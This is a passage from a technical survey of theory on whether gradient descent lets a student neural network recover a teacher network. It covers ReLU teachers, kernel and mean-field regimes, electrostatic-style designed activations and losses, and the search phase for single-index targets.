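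Zhu, Liu and Cevher (2025), in *How Gradient Descent Balances Features*, state a similar theorem for k orthogonal ReLU teacher nodes of equal length. If mₗ student nodes gather around teacher node l, each has a length between |v|/(4mₗ) and 4|v|/mₗ, and the loss falls like 1/T³. The student nodes start very short, and each must start at an angle clearly below 90 degrees to one teacher node and almost perpendicular to all others. An ordinary random start does not meet this condition, because random directions in high dimension are almost perpendicular to every teacher node.

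In the first phase of their proof, while the weights are tiny, each student node turns until it points almost exactly along its nearest teacher node. This conflicts with the two-node case. With two perpendicular teacher nodes, even a very short student node that starts along one of them turns towards the bisector, because the other teacher node also pulls on it. The claim about the first phase therefore looks doubtful. The final phase, which starts from student nodes that already line up with their teachers and have nearly the right total length, does not depend on that claim. In experiments with two or four teacher nodes and 12 to 40 student nodes in 100 dimensions, the student nodes lined up with teacher nodes by the end of training.

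In none of these theorems does plain gradient descent run from ordinary random weights to zero loss on a teacher with several ReLU nodes:

| Theorem | Student width | Start | Algorithm | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | equal, at most d | near the teacher, from a tensor method | gradient descent with fresh examples, smooth activation | exponential |
| Zhang and colleagues | equal, at most d | near the teacher, from a tensor method | gradient descent on one data set | exponential, down to a squared distance of order d log N/N for N examples |
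| Li and Yuan | d, as for the teacher | student and teacher both near the identity | SGD | squared distance of order d³ log T/T |
| Akiyama and Suzuki | equal, at most d | no special start | noisy, then plain gradient descent | polynomial time |
| Zhou and colleagues | any, from the teacher's upwards | loss below a threshold | gradient descent, activation \|z\| | 1/T |
| Zhou and Ge | exponential in r | random | one large step, a convex fit, then gradient descent with decreasing weight decay | loss ε in time polynomial in 1/ε |
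| Li, Ma and Zhang | polynomial in d | random | gradient descent that freezes long nodes | loss of order 1/d^(1+Q) in polynomial time |
| Xu and Du | two or more, for one teacher node | tiny random weights | gradient descent | 1/T³, with a matching lower bound for gradient flow |
| Zhu and colleagues | at least k, for k orthogonal teacher nodes | tiny weights, each node already leaning to one teacher node | gradient descent | 1/T³ |

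## Students so wide that the analysis changes

Students with many spare nodes have convergence guarantees from ordinary random weights. The proofs use two simplifications that appear as the number n of student nodes grows. In the kernel regime, the hidden weights barely move and the student behaves like a linear model. In the mean-field limit, the hidden weights move, but there are so many nodes that a distribution over weight vectors can describe them. The factor in front of the output sum determines which simplification applies.

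### The output factor

The student is g(x) = s·Σ aᵣσ(wᵣ·x), where σ is the ReLU and s is either 1/√n or 1/n. The output weights aᵣ are fixed at +1 or −1, and the hidden vectors wᵣ start as random unit vectors. The nodes come in pairs with the same initial wᵣ and opposite aᵣ, so the student's output starts at zero. The teacher is the linear function u·x with |u| = 1, and the inputs are Gaussian.

The first gradient for node r is −½s·aᵣu. One step of gradient descent therefore moves the positive nodes along u and the negative ones along −u, all by the same distance ε. Because σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, the random starting directions average out in a wide student, and the new output is close to ½nsε (u·x). It matches the teacher when ε = 2/(ns). In high dimension almost every node starts nearly perpendicular to u, which gives the following angles:

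| Width n | Distance moved, s = 1/√n | Angle turned | Distance moved, s = 1/n | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 11° | 2 | 63° |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1.1° | 2 | 63° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.1° | 2 | 63° |

At width 10,000 both students fit the teacher to within about 1.4%. With s = 1/n, every hidden vector ends up within 30 degrees of u or −u. With s = 1/√n, the hidden vectors still point in essentially random directions, and the fit comes from the sum of 10,000 tiny changes. The step size is 4 with s = 1/√n and 4n with s = 1/n. The extra factor of n is the speed-up of time used in papers on the mean-field limit.

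The starting size of the output weights matters in the same way as s. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, combine the two into one coefficient, which is 1 in the kernel scaling and 1/√n in the mean-field scaling. PyTorch's default has no factor s but starts the output weights small, so its coefficient is also 1. A network with this default is also in the kernel regime in the infinite-width limit with small steps. But real networks with this default learn features, plausibly because they have finite width and take larger steps.

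### Zero training loss with almost motionless weights

When the student's output is scaled by 1/√n, gradient descent fits any N training examples if the student is wide enough, the labels are bounded and no two inputs are parallel. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* for inputs of length one, hidden weights that start as standard Gaussian vectors, and output weights fixed at random signs.

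The proof follows the student's N predictions instead of its weights. Write p for the list of predictions and y for the list of labels. Under gradient flow

dp/dt = H (y − p)

where the entry of the matrix H for inputs xᵢ and xⱼ is xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of nodes that are active on both. If the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ/2 for some λ > 0, the squared error |y − p|² shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt). Three estimates keep it there:

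1. At the start, H is close to its average over random weights, the neural tangent kernel matrix. Its entries are (xᵢ·xⱼ)(π − θ)/(2π), where θ is the angle between the two inputs. Let λ be its smallest eigenvalue, which is positive when no two inputs are parallel.
2. H changes only when a node switches on or off at a training input. A node that has moved a distance R can have switched at xᵢ only if its starting value wᵣ·xᵢ was within R of zero, which has probability below R. If every node moves less than about λ/N², the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ/2.
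3. Each node moves at a speed of at most √(N/n)·|y − p|. Since the error decays exponentially, the total distance is at most of order N/(λ√n).

Once n is of order N⁶/λ⁴, the distance in the third estimate is below the limit in the second, so no node moves far enough to disrupt the decay. The width the theorem requires also includes a factor of 1/δ³, where δ is the failure probability. With 1,000 examples, N⁶ alone is 10¹⁸ nodes.

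Later proofs need far fewer nodes. According to Tsipory and colleagues, the best noiseless result for two-layer networks under the standard scaling needs a width of order N^(5/3), or about 100,000 nodes for N = 1,000 examples.

Noisy gradients make the argument harder because they push the weights away from their starting values. Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, multiply every input by fresh random factors at each step. Their general theorem requires a width of order N⁴K²/(λ⁴δ²τ²) for K steps and starting weights of standard deviation τ. The expected loss then falls at a linear rate to a floor set by the noise, and each hidden vector moves by at most order τλ/N. Lowering the loss by a constant factor takes about N²/λ² steps, because the step size can be at most of order λ/N², so the required width grows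 like N⁸/λ⁸.

Tsipory and colleagues instead add Gaussian noise and weight decay to gradient flow, matched in strength so that the two alone would preserve the starting distribution of the weights. Anything that was exponentially unlikely at the start, such as a nearly singular H, then stays unlikely throughout training, even if individual weights travel far. For two layers and a smooth, bounded activation, a width of order N² is enough, up to logarithmic factors. In their experiments, the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the weights turned substantially away from their starting direction, so training had left the kernel regime. The loss settles at a positive floor as long as the noise continues. Switching the noise off later takes the loss to zero with high probability if the input dimension is small compared with √N.

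### Why this says little about the teacher

None of these theorems uses a teacher. Du and colleagues assume only that the labels are bounded, so their proof also holds for random labels, where there is nothing to learn. Tsipory and colleagues use this to derive a limit on the noise. If the noise variance shrinks more slowly than 1/N, an earlier bound by Harel and colleagues implies that training and test error are close. A student that fitted random labels under such noise would also predict the random labels of new inputs, which is impossible. Any guarantee of fitting arbitrary labels must therefore use less noise.

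In the kernel regime, the student's output is almost linear in the small changes to its weights, so training amounts to linear regression on features fixed at random initialization. These features have no preferred direction, so to fit polynomials of degree ℓ, the model must estimate a separate coefficient for each independent one. In d variables there are about d^ℓ/ℓ! of these, or about four million for d = 100 and ℓ = 4. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that such a model needs about d^ℓ examples to fit polynomials of degree ℓ, even when the target depends on only one direction.

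For a single ReLU teacher node of length one, the Hermite terms of degrees zero to two account for all but 0.011 of its mean square of 0.5, so a kernel model with somewhat more than d² examples can fit about 98% of it. The ReLU has no degree-three term, so the next improvement comes at degree four. For d = 100, that improvement raises the number of examples needed from around 10,000 to around 100 million and still leaves an error of 0.005. A single student node needs only about d examples.

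Yehudai and Shamir proved a stronger negative result in 2019. Random features chosen without knowledge of the target cannot approximate even one ReLU node on Gaussian inputs unless the number of features or the size of the output weights is exponential in d. This is compatible with the 98% figure because the weights of their ReLU node grow with d, so a fixed error is a tiny fraction of the node's output when d is large.

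### The student as a distribution

With the factor 1/n, the student's output is an average over its nodes. As n grows, the average becomes an integral over a distribution μ of output weights a and hidden vectors w:

g(x) = ∫ a σ(w·x) dμ(a, w)

The loss is a convex function of μ, because mixing two students half and half averages their outputs, and the squared error of an average is at most the average of the squared errors. So if training could remove nodes in one place and create them in another, it would never get stuck.

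Gradient descent can only move nodes continuously, so a distribution can be stationary even when adding a node in an empty direction would lower the loss. Chizat and Bach (2018) addressed this by starting with nodes in every direction. Their theorem, as restated in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* (Chizat, Colombo and colleagues, 2026), covers gradient flow in which nodes can also grow and shrink. If the starting distribution covers all directions and the flow converges, the limit is a global minimum.

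The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the flow converges to a distribution that is not optimal. By convexity, there is a region of directions where adding small nodes would lower the loss. The flow is continuous, so it cannot empty that region in finite time, and some nodes remain there. A ReLU node with both layers trained grows at a rate proportional to its size, so these nodes grow exponentially, which contradicts convergence.

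The theorem assumes convergence instead of proving it, and it gives no rate. Du and colleagues add that its treatment of the ReLU is formal, not rigorous. The theorem also requires infinitely many neurons, so it does not conflict with the spurious minima that Safran and Shamir found for finite students, which have no neurons in most directions.

Chizat and colleagues prove convergence at a polynomial rate for infinitely wide ReLU networks. The proof requires the student to start close to the teacher and the teacher to be a smooth distribution over directions, which excludes teachers with finitely many nodes. A simpler model, with a potential about as smooth as the ReLU's, explains why the rate is slow. In that model, the part of the difference between student and teacher at frequency q decays at a rate proportional to q^(−d) for d-dimensional inputs. With d = 10, a component with twice the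 frequency decays about 1,000 times more slowly.

### Recovering the nodes with a sparse penalty

For a finite teacher, the distribution should end up concentrated at the teacher's vectors. Akiyama and Suzuki (2021), in *On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, achieve this by adding the penalty λΣ|aᵢ||wᵢ| to the loss. This penalises the distribution's total mass and, like any penalty on absolute values, favours solutions with few non-zero parts. Their teacher has k orthogonal ReLU nodes with positive output weights, the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, and the labels have no noise.

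Their first theorem is that, with polynomially many examples and a small enough λ, the penalised problem has exactly one solution. This solution is a network with k nodes whose squared distances to the teacher's nodes add up to order kλ², so it approaches the teacher as λ shrinks. At a solution, the average product of the remaining error and the output of a unit-length node equals λ in the directions that carry mass and is at most λ in all others. The proof shows that only k directions reach λ, each near a teacher node.

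Their second theorem shows that gradient descent finds this solution if the step size for node i is

α |aᵢ||wᵢ| / (aᵢ² + |wᵢ|²)

for a small constant α. The hidden vectors start with length one and the output weights at ±2/n. The formula then makes each output weight grow or shrink by a percentage at each step, while the direction of the node changes by only about α/n² or less. Early training thus picks out the nodes that already point in useful directions. Once the loss is low enough, the remaining nodes converge to the solution at a linear rate.

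Selecting nodes in this way works only if some node starts near each teacher vector. Getting within 0.1 of every point on the sphere takes on the order of 10^(d−1) random directions, or about a billion for d = 10. The theorem also requires n to be at least of order e^(1/α²)/α. For α = 0.1, the exponential alone is about 10⁴³.

Actual training needs much less width. In an experiment with five teacher nodes, five input dimensions and 100 examples, a student with 100 nodes fitted the teacher, while a student with five got stuck. Akiyama and Suzuki expect that with fewer nodes gradient descent may also turn the student's nodes towards the teacher's vectors, but have not proved it.

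### From infinite to polynomial width

A guarantee for the mean-field limit applies to a real network only if the network stays close to the limit during training. A student with n random nodes starts at a squared distance of order 1/n from the infinite one, but this gap can grow. The standard estimate allows it to grow by a factor of e^(Lt) after time t, where L bounds how fast the gradient changes with the weights. For training times up to about log d, the factor is at most about d^L, so polynomially many nodes are enough. For training times polynomial in d, the estimate requires exponentially many nodes.

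*Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) proved the first polynomial bound on the width needed for such long training times. The teacher is a single node, the student uses the same activation function, and the information exponent q is at least four. A student node's correlation ρ with the teacher starts near 1/√d and grows at a speed proportional to ρ^(q−1). A small error in ρ grows at a relative rate proportional to (q − 1)ρ^(q−2), which is q − 1 times the relative growth rate of ρ itself, so the error has grown by a factor of about d^((q−1)/2) by the time ρ is near one. For q = 4 and d = 100, that factor is 1,000. The search takes a time of order 100, for which the standard estimate would give a factor of something like e¹⁰⁰.

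The complete proof must also keep errors from growing as they pass between nodes. It requires d^(13q) nodes and a similarly large polynomial number of examples. For q = 4 and d = 100 this is 10¹⁰⁴ nodes, so the theorem shows how the width scales but doesn't give a usable size. The number of examples grows with the lowest degree in the target, while for a kernel model it grows with the highest, so the network needs fewer examples when the two degrees are far apart.

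A second result covers the end of training. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) shows that errors grow at a rate at most proportional to √L, where L is now the loss of the infinite student, so over the whole of training they grow by a factor of at most exp(C∫√L dt) for some constant C. If the loss falls faster than 1/t², this integral is finite, and a number of nodes, examples and gradient steps polynomial in d/ε is enough to reach loss ε. The mean squared gap between the two students' outputs shrinks like n^(−1/2) when the loss falls like 1/t³, and like 1/n when it falls faster than 1/t⁶.

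This condition on the loss is an assumption about the infinite student. In experiments on synthetic targets, it often held when the target distribution was smooth enough. The condition does not help when the initial search is long, because the loss stays high throughout the search, so the integral is polynomial in d and its exponential is again exponential in d. The theorem also requires a smooth activation. Glasgow and Bruna believe they could adapt the proof to ReLU nodes of fixed length, but when nodes can shrink towards zero, the gradient becomes too unstable for their method.

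## A network whose activation function was designed for gradient descent

A good starting point or spare student nodes can get gradient descent past the traps that an activation such as the ReLU creates. Panigrahy, Ali Rahimi, Sushant Sachdeva and Qiuyi Zhang instead looked for an activation that creates no traps for a student the same size as its teacher. They used electrostatics to find one, though it is very different from the activations that practitioners use.

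### Weight vectors as charges

The squared loss is a sum of interaction potentials Φ over pairs of nodes. Keep the output weights fixed and let the hidden weights follow gradient flow. Student node i then moves with velocity

dwᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ ∇Φ(wᵢ, vⱼ) − Σₗ aᵢaₗ ∇Φ(wᵢ, wₗ)

where the second sum runs over the other student nodes and ∇ differentiates with respect to wᵢ. In general a node also exerts a force on itself, because Φ(w, w) can change with w. For a ReLU node it equals ½|w|², which pulls the weights towards zero. Panigrahy and colleagues avoid this by considering only potentials that depend on the difference w − v, so that Φ(w, w) is a constant, which they set to one. A node with such a potential does not compute a function of the weighted sum w·x. Its output σ(x, w) can depend on the input and the weights in any way.

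If Φ decreases with the distance r between the two weight vectors, then ∇Φ(w, v) points from w towards v. If all output weights are also positive, the teacher's weight vectors behave like fixed protons with charges bⱼ, and the student's like moving electrons with charges −aᵢ. With three inputs and Φ = 1/r, the force is exactly the inverse-square law of electrostatics. The one difference is that the force here sets a student node's velocity instead of its acceleration, so the node cannot overshoot or orbit.

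The student recovers the teacher if every electron comes to rest on a different proton.

### Earnshaw's theorem

According to Earnshaw's theorem in electrostatics, fixed charges cannot hold a free charge in stable equilibrium in empty space. The proof uses the second derivatives of 1/r. The second derivative along the first coordinate axis is (3x₁² − r²)/r⁵, and the other two have the same form. Their sum is (3r² − 3r²)/r⁵ = 0. A function whose second derivatives along the axes sum to zero is harmonic.

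As a function of one student node's position, the loss is a weighted sum of such terms, so it is also harmonic except where the node touches another charge. Its second derivatives therefore sum to zero. This sum is the trace of the Hessian, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues, so either at least one eigenvalue is negative and the loss falls along its eigenvector, or all of them are zero.

Suppose a student node lies midway between two teacher nodes, at distance one from each, and all three have output weight one. The forces on the student node cancel. The second derivative of the loss is −4 along the line through the teachers and +2 in each of the two perpendicular directions. The student node is therefore stable against sideways pushes, but even a tiny push along the line sends it to one of the teachers.

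In d dimensions the harmonic potential is r^(2−d), or −log r when d = 2. Under this potential, two student nodes whose output weights have the same sign never merge, because their repulsion becomes infinite as they approach each other. A student node can come to rest only on a teacher node.

### Why no activation produces the electric potential

Since Φ is an average product of two nodes' outputs, Φ(w, w) is the mean square of one node's output. The electric potential is infinite at w = v, so the output of a node that produced it would have an infinite mean square.

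Rounding off the peak of the potential also breaks the argument, because in two or more dimensions a potential that is finite everywhere, peaks at r = 0 and fades to zero at large distances cannot be harmonic all the way down to r = 0. A second weakness of the theorem is that it allows a Hessian that is entirely zero, in which case the trace does not identify a direction in which the loss falls.

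A potential that depends only on w − v does come from some activation, for standard Gaussian inputs, if its Fourier transform is nowhere negative (and it satisfies some technical conditions). The activation is then

σ(x, w) = (2π)^(d/4) · e^(|x|²/4) · h(x − w)

where the Fourier transform of h is the square root of that of Φ. The exponential factor cancels the Gaussian density of the inputs, so Φ is the overlap of two copies of h, one centred at w and one at v.

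### λ-harmonic potentials

Panigrahy and colleagues require the second derivatives of the potential Φ to sum to λΦ, for some λ > 0, instead of to zero. They call such a potential λ-harmonic. Two examples with λ = 1 are e^(−r) in one dimension and e^(−r)/r in three dimensions. The second is the potential of a screened charge in physics.

The output weights now have to be trained as well. Pick a student node at w and leave all others where they are. Write R(w) for the average product of this node's output and the error that the other student nodes leave:

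R(w) = Σⱼ bⱼ Φ(w, vⱼ) − Σₗ aₗ Φ(w, wₗ)

Up to a constant, the loss as a function of this node is ½a² − aR(w). The best output weight is a = R(w), which lowers the loss by ½R(w)². Away from the other charges, R is λ-harmonic, meaning its second derivatives sum to λR. It therefore curves upwards on average where it is positive, so it cannot have a peak there, and likewise it cannot have a trough where it is negative. The node can therefore always move to a place where it removes more of the error.

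The trace of the loss's Hessian over the node's position is −λa², where a is the node's output weight, so it is negative unless a is zero. If several student nodes share a position, the same calculation applies when they move together, with a replaced by the sum of their output weights. If that sum is zero at every position, the student outputs zero for every input. So at any local minimum, either a student node is at the same position as a teacher node or the student's output is zero everywhere.

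This argument does not prevent two student nodes from settling on the same teacher node while another teacher node has none.

### Building the activation

In two or more dimensions, λ-harmonic potentials are still infinite at r = 0, so Panigrahy and colleagues construct a finite potential that is λ-harmonic only at distances above a chosen ε. The construction is in the full version of their paper, *Electron-Proton Dynamics in Deep Learning* (2017).

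The construction starts from nodes whose h equals one inside a ball of diameter t and zero outside. The potential of two such nodes is the volume of the overlap between their balls, which is zero when the centres are more than t apart. A mixture of these potentials over all diameters t ≥ ε, with positive weights, still has a non-negative Fourier transform. With the right weights, the mixture equals the λ-harmonic potential exactly at distances r ≥ ε.

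The weights come from matching the derivative of order d − 1. This works only if the overlap volume has a positive leading coefficient at that order, which it does when d ≡ 3 (mod 4), so for d = 3, 7, 11 and so on. There is no evidence that the other dimensions are fundamentally different.

Computing the activation then requires the square root of a Fourier transform, which has no simple formula. The activation also depends on ε, so a more accurate result needs a different activation function in both the teacher and the student.

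### One node, then all of them

The first theorem applies to a teacher whose number of nodes is polynomial in d. The teacher's weight vectors are widely spread, because each entry is Gaussian with variance of order d log d, and its output weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, there is a starting point from which some student node is within ε of some teacher node after at most (d/ε)^(O(d)) steps.

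The algorithm takes a gradient step when the gradient is large. When the gradient is small, it computes the Hessian and moves along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue. It stops when a step lowers the objective by less than a set minimum. The objective is the population loss plus a penalty |a|² that keeps the output weights bounded. Panigrahy and colleagues believe that adding noise to ordinary gradient descent would serve the same purpose as the Hessian steps.

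The initialization has to keep the student from ending up as the zero function. One student node starts at the origin with the output weight that minimizes the loss, which makes the loss very slightly lower than that of a student that outputs zero. The objective never rises, so the algorithm cannot end with all output weights close to zero. A node with a substantial output weight can only stop near a teacher node.

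The second theorem covers the whole teacher, but the algorithm trains one student node at a time:

1. Draw random positions until one is within distance d of a teacher node. This takes (log d)^(O(d)) draws. From there, that teacher's pull dominates, because the others are much further away and the potential falls at least as fast as e^(−r), up to polynomial factors.
2. Train this node's position and output weight with all later student nodes switched off. It settles extremely close to the teacher node and acquires the same output weight.
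3. Freeze it and start the next node. The frozen node cancels the force of the teacher node it sits on, so a second student node there would have an output weight near zero and could not have lowered the loss.

After at most (d/ε)^(O(d)) steps in total, the student is within (d/ε)^(−O(d)) of the teacher, up to reordering of the nodes. Panigrahy and colleagues train the nodes one at a time because they could not control the forces between student nodes when they all move at once.

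### What the bounds allow

The theorem proves that gradient descent reaches the right weights, but not that it does so faster than exhaustive search. Its bound is (d/ε)^(O(d)) steps. The teacher's weight vectors lie in a ball of radius of order d log d, and a grid fine enough to come within ε of every point in that ball also has (d/ε)^(O(d)) points.

Gradient descent is slow here because the potential becomes tiny as nodes move apart. For d = 11 and ε = 0.1, two nodes at distance 10 have a potential of at most 10⁻²⁰, compared with 1 when they coincide. Almost everywhere, the landscape has no traps but is practically flat. The proof of the second theorem guarantees only that a node's starting loss is lower than that of a switched-off node by an amount of order (d/ε)^(−18d), which is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁴ for these values.

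The assumption of infinitely many samples matters more here than in the ReLU results. Nearly all of a designed node's mean square comes from inputs within a distance of order ε of its weight vector. The inputs have length about √d, while the teacher's weight vectors have length of order d or more. In 11 dimensions, with the constant in the variance set to one, a typical teacher vector has length 17 and a typical input has length 3.3. The probability that a Gaussian input has length 17 or more is about 10⁻⁵⁵, so no real data set would contain any of the inputs that make up nearly all of the loss.

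### Gaussian, sign and polynomial activations

The full version also treats potentials with an explicit activation, under stronger assumptions about the weights.

A Gaussian bump activation gives the potential e^(−cr²/2), whose second derivatives have a positive sum wherever r² > d/c. With all output weights fixed at one, shifting every student node by the same vector preserves the distances between them, so only the attraction to the teacher changes. If every student node is further than √(d/c) from every teacher node, the loss has negative curvature in some direction. So when c is of order d/ε, any local minimum has a student node within √ε of a teacher node.

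This landscape is also almost flat. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, c is about 1,000, and two nodes at distance one have a potential of e^(−500), or about 10⁻²¹⁷. The theorem therefore requires a point where the gradient is exponentially small and any negative eigenvalues of the Hessian are exponentially small in magnitude.

If σ(z) is the sign of z, the potential of two nodes at angle α is 1 − 2α/π. With two inputs, unit weight vectors lie on a circle, and each teacher node pulls a student node towards it with a force that does not depend on the distance. For a single student node with a trainable output weight, the slope of the loss is constant on each arc between neighbouring teacher directions vⱼ and their opposites −vⱼ. If the teacher's output weights are random, this slope is almost surely not zero, so every local minimum lies at one of the directions vⱼ or −vⱼ.

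With k student nodes and all output weights equal to one, the full version proves that the only strict local minima are the global ones. The main step is a parity argument. An isolated student node is acted on by k protons and k − 1 other electrons, which have a net charge of one. The charges in the half-circles to its left and right are whole numbers that add up to one, so they cannot be equal, and the node moves towards the side with the larger charge.

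The word "strict" excludes a case in which training fails. Two student nodes that point in opposite directions cancel each other's outputs, and the pair can rotate together without changing the loss. Suppose the teacher has two perpendicular nodes. If one student node starts between them and the other starts in the opposite quadrant, the teacher's forces on each student node cancel, and the student nodes repel each other until they point in exactly opposite directions. They stay there because any small change that breaks the alignment raises the loss. The student network then outputs zero, which happens for at least one in eight random starts.

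The result for sign nodes is weaker in higher dimensions. If k student nodes fit a single teacher node with a loss below some constant, at least one student node has an inner product of order 1/√k or more with the teacher node.

If the activation is the Hermite polynomial of degree m, the potential between unit vectors w and v is (w·v)^m. If the teacher's vectors are orthonormal and m is at least three, the loss for a single student node with a trained output weight has local minima only at teacher nodes (up to sign). At any other stationary point, the student has components along at least two teacher vectors, and the loss has curvature −2m(m − 2)a² as the student rotates from one toward the other. For m = 2 this curvature is zero, consistent with the rotational freedom of squared nodes. The full version states without proof that training one node at a time then takes polynomial time.

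### Experiments with sigmoid networks

In their experiments, Panigrahy and colleagues used a sigmoid with values between −1 and 1 at every node, including the output, instead of these activations. They generated teacher networks with random Gaussian weights and trained student networks of the same shape by gradient descent. A random guess has a mean squared error of about 1.

| Layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 20 | Width 40 |
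|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0015 | 0.0017 | 0.0018 | 0.0019 |
| 3 | 0.0033 | 0.0264 | 0.1503 | 0.2362 |
| 5 | 0.0036 | 0.0579 | 0.2400 | 0.4397 |
| 17 | 0.0845 | 0.3862 | 0.4934 | 0.5777 |

Two-layer students stayed below 0.002 even with 125 nodes. With a third layer the error grew more than seventyfold between widths 5 and 40.

These experiments do not test the theory. With a sigmoid at the output, the loss no longer splits into pairs of nodes, so there are no charges and no potential. The experiments also measure only error, not recovery, as Panigrahy and colleagues point out. The failures of deeper networks are hard to interpret because a million steps of size 10⁻⁵ amount to only 10 units of gradient-flow time, so some of those students may have been still learning slowly when training stopped.

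### Redesigning the loss

Ge and colleagues kept the teacher's activation function but changed the loss that gradient descent minimises. In their experiments too, gradient descent on the squared loss got stuck when the student was a ReLU network of the same size as the teacher.

Their first remedy still uses a ReLU teacher to generate the labels, but the student's activation keeps only the degree-two and degree-four terms of the ReLU's Hermite expansion. The student then has to match only the teacher's tables of products at those degrees. SGD recovered randomly generated teachers this way, as long as every weight vector was rescaled to length one after each step. Ge and colleagues conjecture that this loss has no spurious minima under mild assumptions, but could not prove it.

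For their theorem they designed a more elaborate objective. For orthonormal teacher vectors, it equals

G = 2√6 |c₄| Σᵢ bᵢ Σⱼ≠ₗ (vᵢ·wⱼ)² (vᵢ·wₗ)² − (μ|c₄|/√6) Σᵢ bᵢ Σⱼ (vᵢ·wⱼ)⁴ + ν Σⱼ (|wⱼ|² − 1)²

where c₄ is the activation's Hermite coefficient at degree four, μ is small and ν is large. The first term is a penalty when two student nodes overlap with the same teacher node. The second rewards a student node for concentrating on one teacher node, and the third keeps the lengths near one.

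The formula contains the unknown teacher vectors, but training does not need them. For a unit vector w, the average of the label times h₄(w·x) is c₄ Σ bᵢ(vᵢ·w)⁴. The products of two squares come from fourth powers through the identity

(s + t)⁴ + (s − t)⁴ − 2s⁴ − 2t⁴ = 12s²t²

So, apart from the length penalty, G is an average of the label times a known polynomial of the input.

If the nodes are viewed as charges, the squared loss makes any two student nodes repel each other wherever they are. In G, two student nodes repel only if they overlap with the same teacher node, so the force depends on three nodes and disappears when each student node matches a different teacher node.

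The proof rotates the coordinates so that the teacher vectors are the axes, then looks at one student node x at a time. With the others held still, G has the form

Σ αᵢxᵢ² − Σ βᵢxᵢ⁴ + ν(|x|² − 1)²

where αᵢ measures how much the other student nodes already occupy axis i. If x has two non-zero coordinates at a stationary point, turning it from one axis towards the other has negative curvature, so at a local minimum every student node lies on a single axis. If two of them shared an axis, another axis would be empty, and one of the two could lower G by turning towards it. The local minima are therefore exactly the teacher's vectors, in any order, with either sign and with slightly altered lengths.

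The term with μ is necessary. Without it, spurious minima appear once the largest teacher output weight is more than twice the smallest.

Every saddle of G also has a direction of clearly negative curvature, so SGD reaches a point within ε of a minimum in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, using polynomially many examples. Linear regression then gives the output weights. The result extends to any linearly independent teacher vectors, but it requires c₄ ≠ 0, which holds for the ReLU, as well as positive output weights and no more nodes than inputs.

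### What carries over to activations in use

Whoever trains the network can choose the loss, so they can use G on any labels produced by a positive combination of ReLU nodes, if the inputs are Gaussian. But the theorems on the designed activation require the teacher to have that activation too, so changing the student's activation would not help if the labels came from a ReLU teacher.

Panigrahy and colleagues suggest their work could guide the design of better activations and mention reports that the exponential linear unit, a smoother relative of the ReLU, trains faster and more accurately. Their theorems do not explain this, because the exponential linear unit is a function of w·x and its potential does not depend on w − v alone.

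The trace argument helps explain why the ReLU is harder. For two ReLU nodes at angle θ, the second derivatives of the potential with respect to w add up to d|v| sin θ/(2π|w|), which is never negative. So in the loss, the other student nodes add to the trace and the teacher nodes subtract from it, much as with charges. But a ReLU node also acts on itself, which adds d/2 to the trace. At the spurious minimum that Safran and Shamir found with six nodes, this self-term adds 3 to the trace for the reversed node, and all the other nodes together subtract only about 0.3.

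## Targets that depend on one or a few hidden directions

The activation that Panigrahy and colleagues designed gives a loss without traps, but gradient descent can still take exponentially long because the loss is nearly flat in most places. In high dimension, ordinary functions cause a milder version of this problem. If a target depends on the input through only one or a few directions, the loss has very little slope until the student has roughly found those directions, and finding them can take almost all of the data.

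Take a single-index target f(x) = σ(v·x), where v is an unknown unit vector and σ, the link function, can be any function of one variable. The student is one node with the same link function, and its weight vector w keeps length one. With Gaussian inputs, the loss depends only on the overlap ρ = w·v:

L = c₁²(1 − ρ) + c₂²(1 − ρ²) + c₃²(1 − ρ³) + …

where the cₖ are the Hermite coefficients of σ. The information exponent p is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 with cₖ ≠ 0. It is 1 for the ReLU, the usual sigmoid and z³, 2 for z² and |z|, and 3 for z³ − 3z.

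### The search phase of online SGD

While ρ is small, the lowest-degree term dominates, and the loss falls with slope pcₚ²ρ^(p−1). At a random start, ρ ≈ 1/√d, so the slope is of order d^(−(p−1)/2). For d = 1,000, this factor is about 0.03 when p = 2 and 0.001 when p = 3.

The noise does not shrink in the same way. The gradient from a single example has d entries of order one, so its length is about √d, and almost all of it is perpendicular to v. After each step the student scales its longer weight vector back to length one, which costs some overlap. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, use this to estimate the search time. Up to constants, a step of size η changes ρ on average by

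ηρ^(p−1) − ½η²dρ

The best step size is ρ^(p−2)/d, which increases the overlap ρ by ρ^(2p−3)/(2d) per example. Solving this as a differential equation from ρ = 1/√d shows that the search takes about d examples for p = 1, d log d for p = 2 and d^(p−1)/(p − 2) for larger p. With p = 3, three quarters of the examples are used to double the initial overlap.

Ben Arous and colleagues proved these rates for online SGD, up to logarithmic factors, and proved matching lower bounds for step sizes in the stable range. Once the overlap exceeds any fixed constant, order d more examples bring it close to one, whatever p is. In their simulations with d = 3,000, runs from random starts used 300,000 examples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z. For either target, 1.5 million examples were enough when runs started from an overlap of 0.5.

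The theorem assumes that the student starts with ρ > 0. Half of all random starts have ρ < 0, and for odd p ≥ 3 these students move towards ρ = 0 and stall there. A student with many nodes has some that start with ρ > 0.

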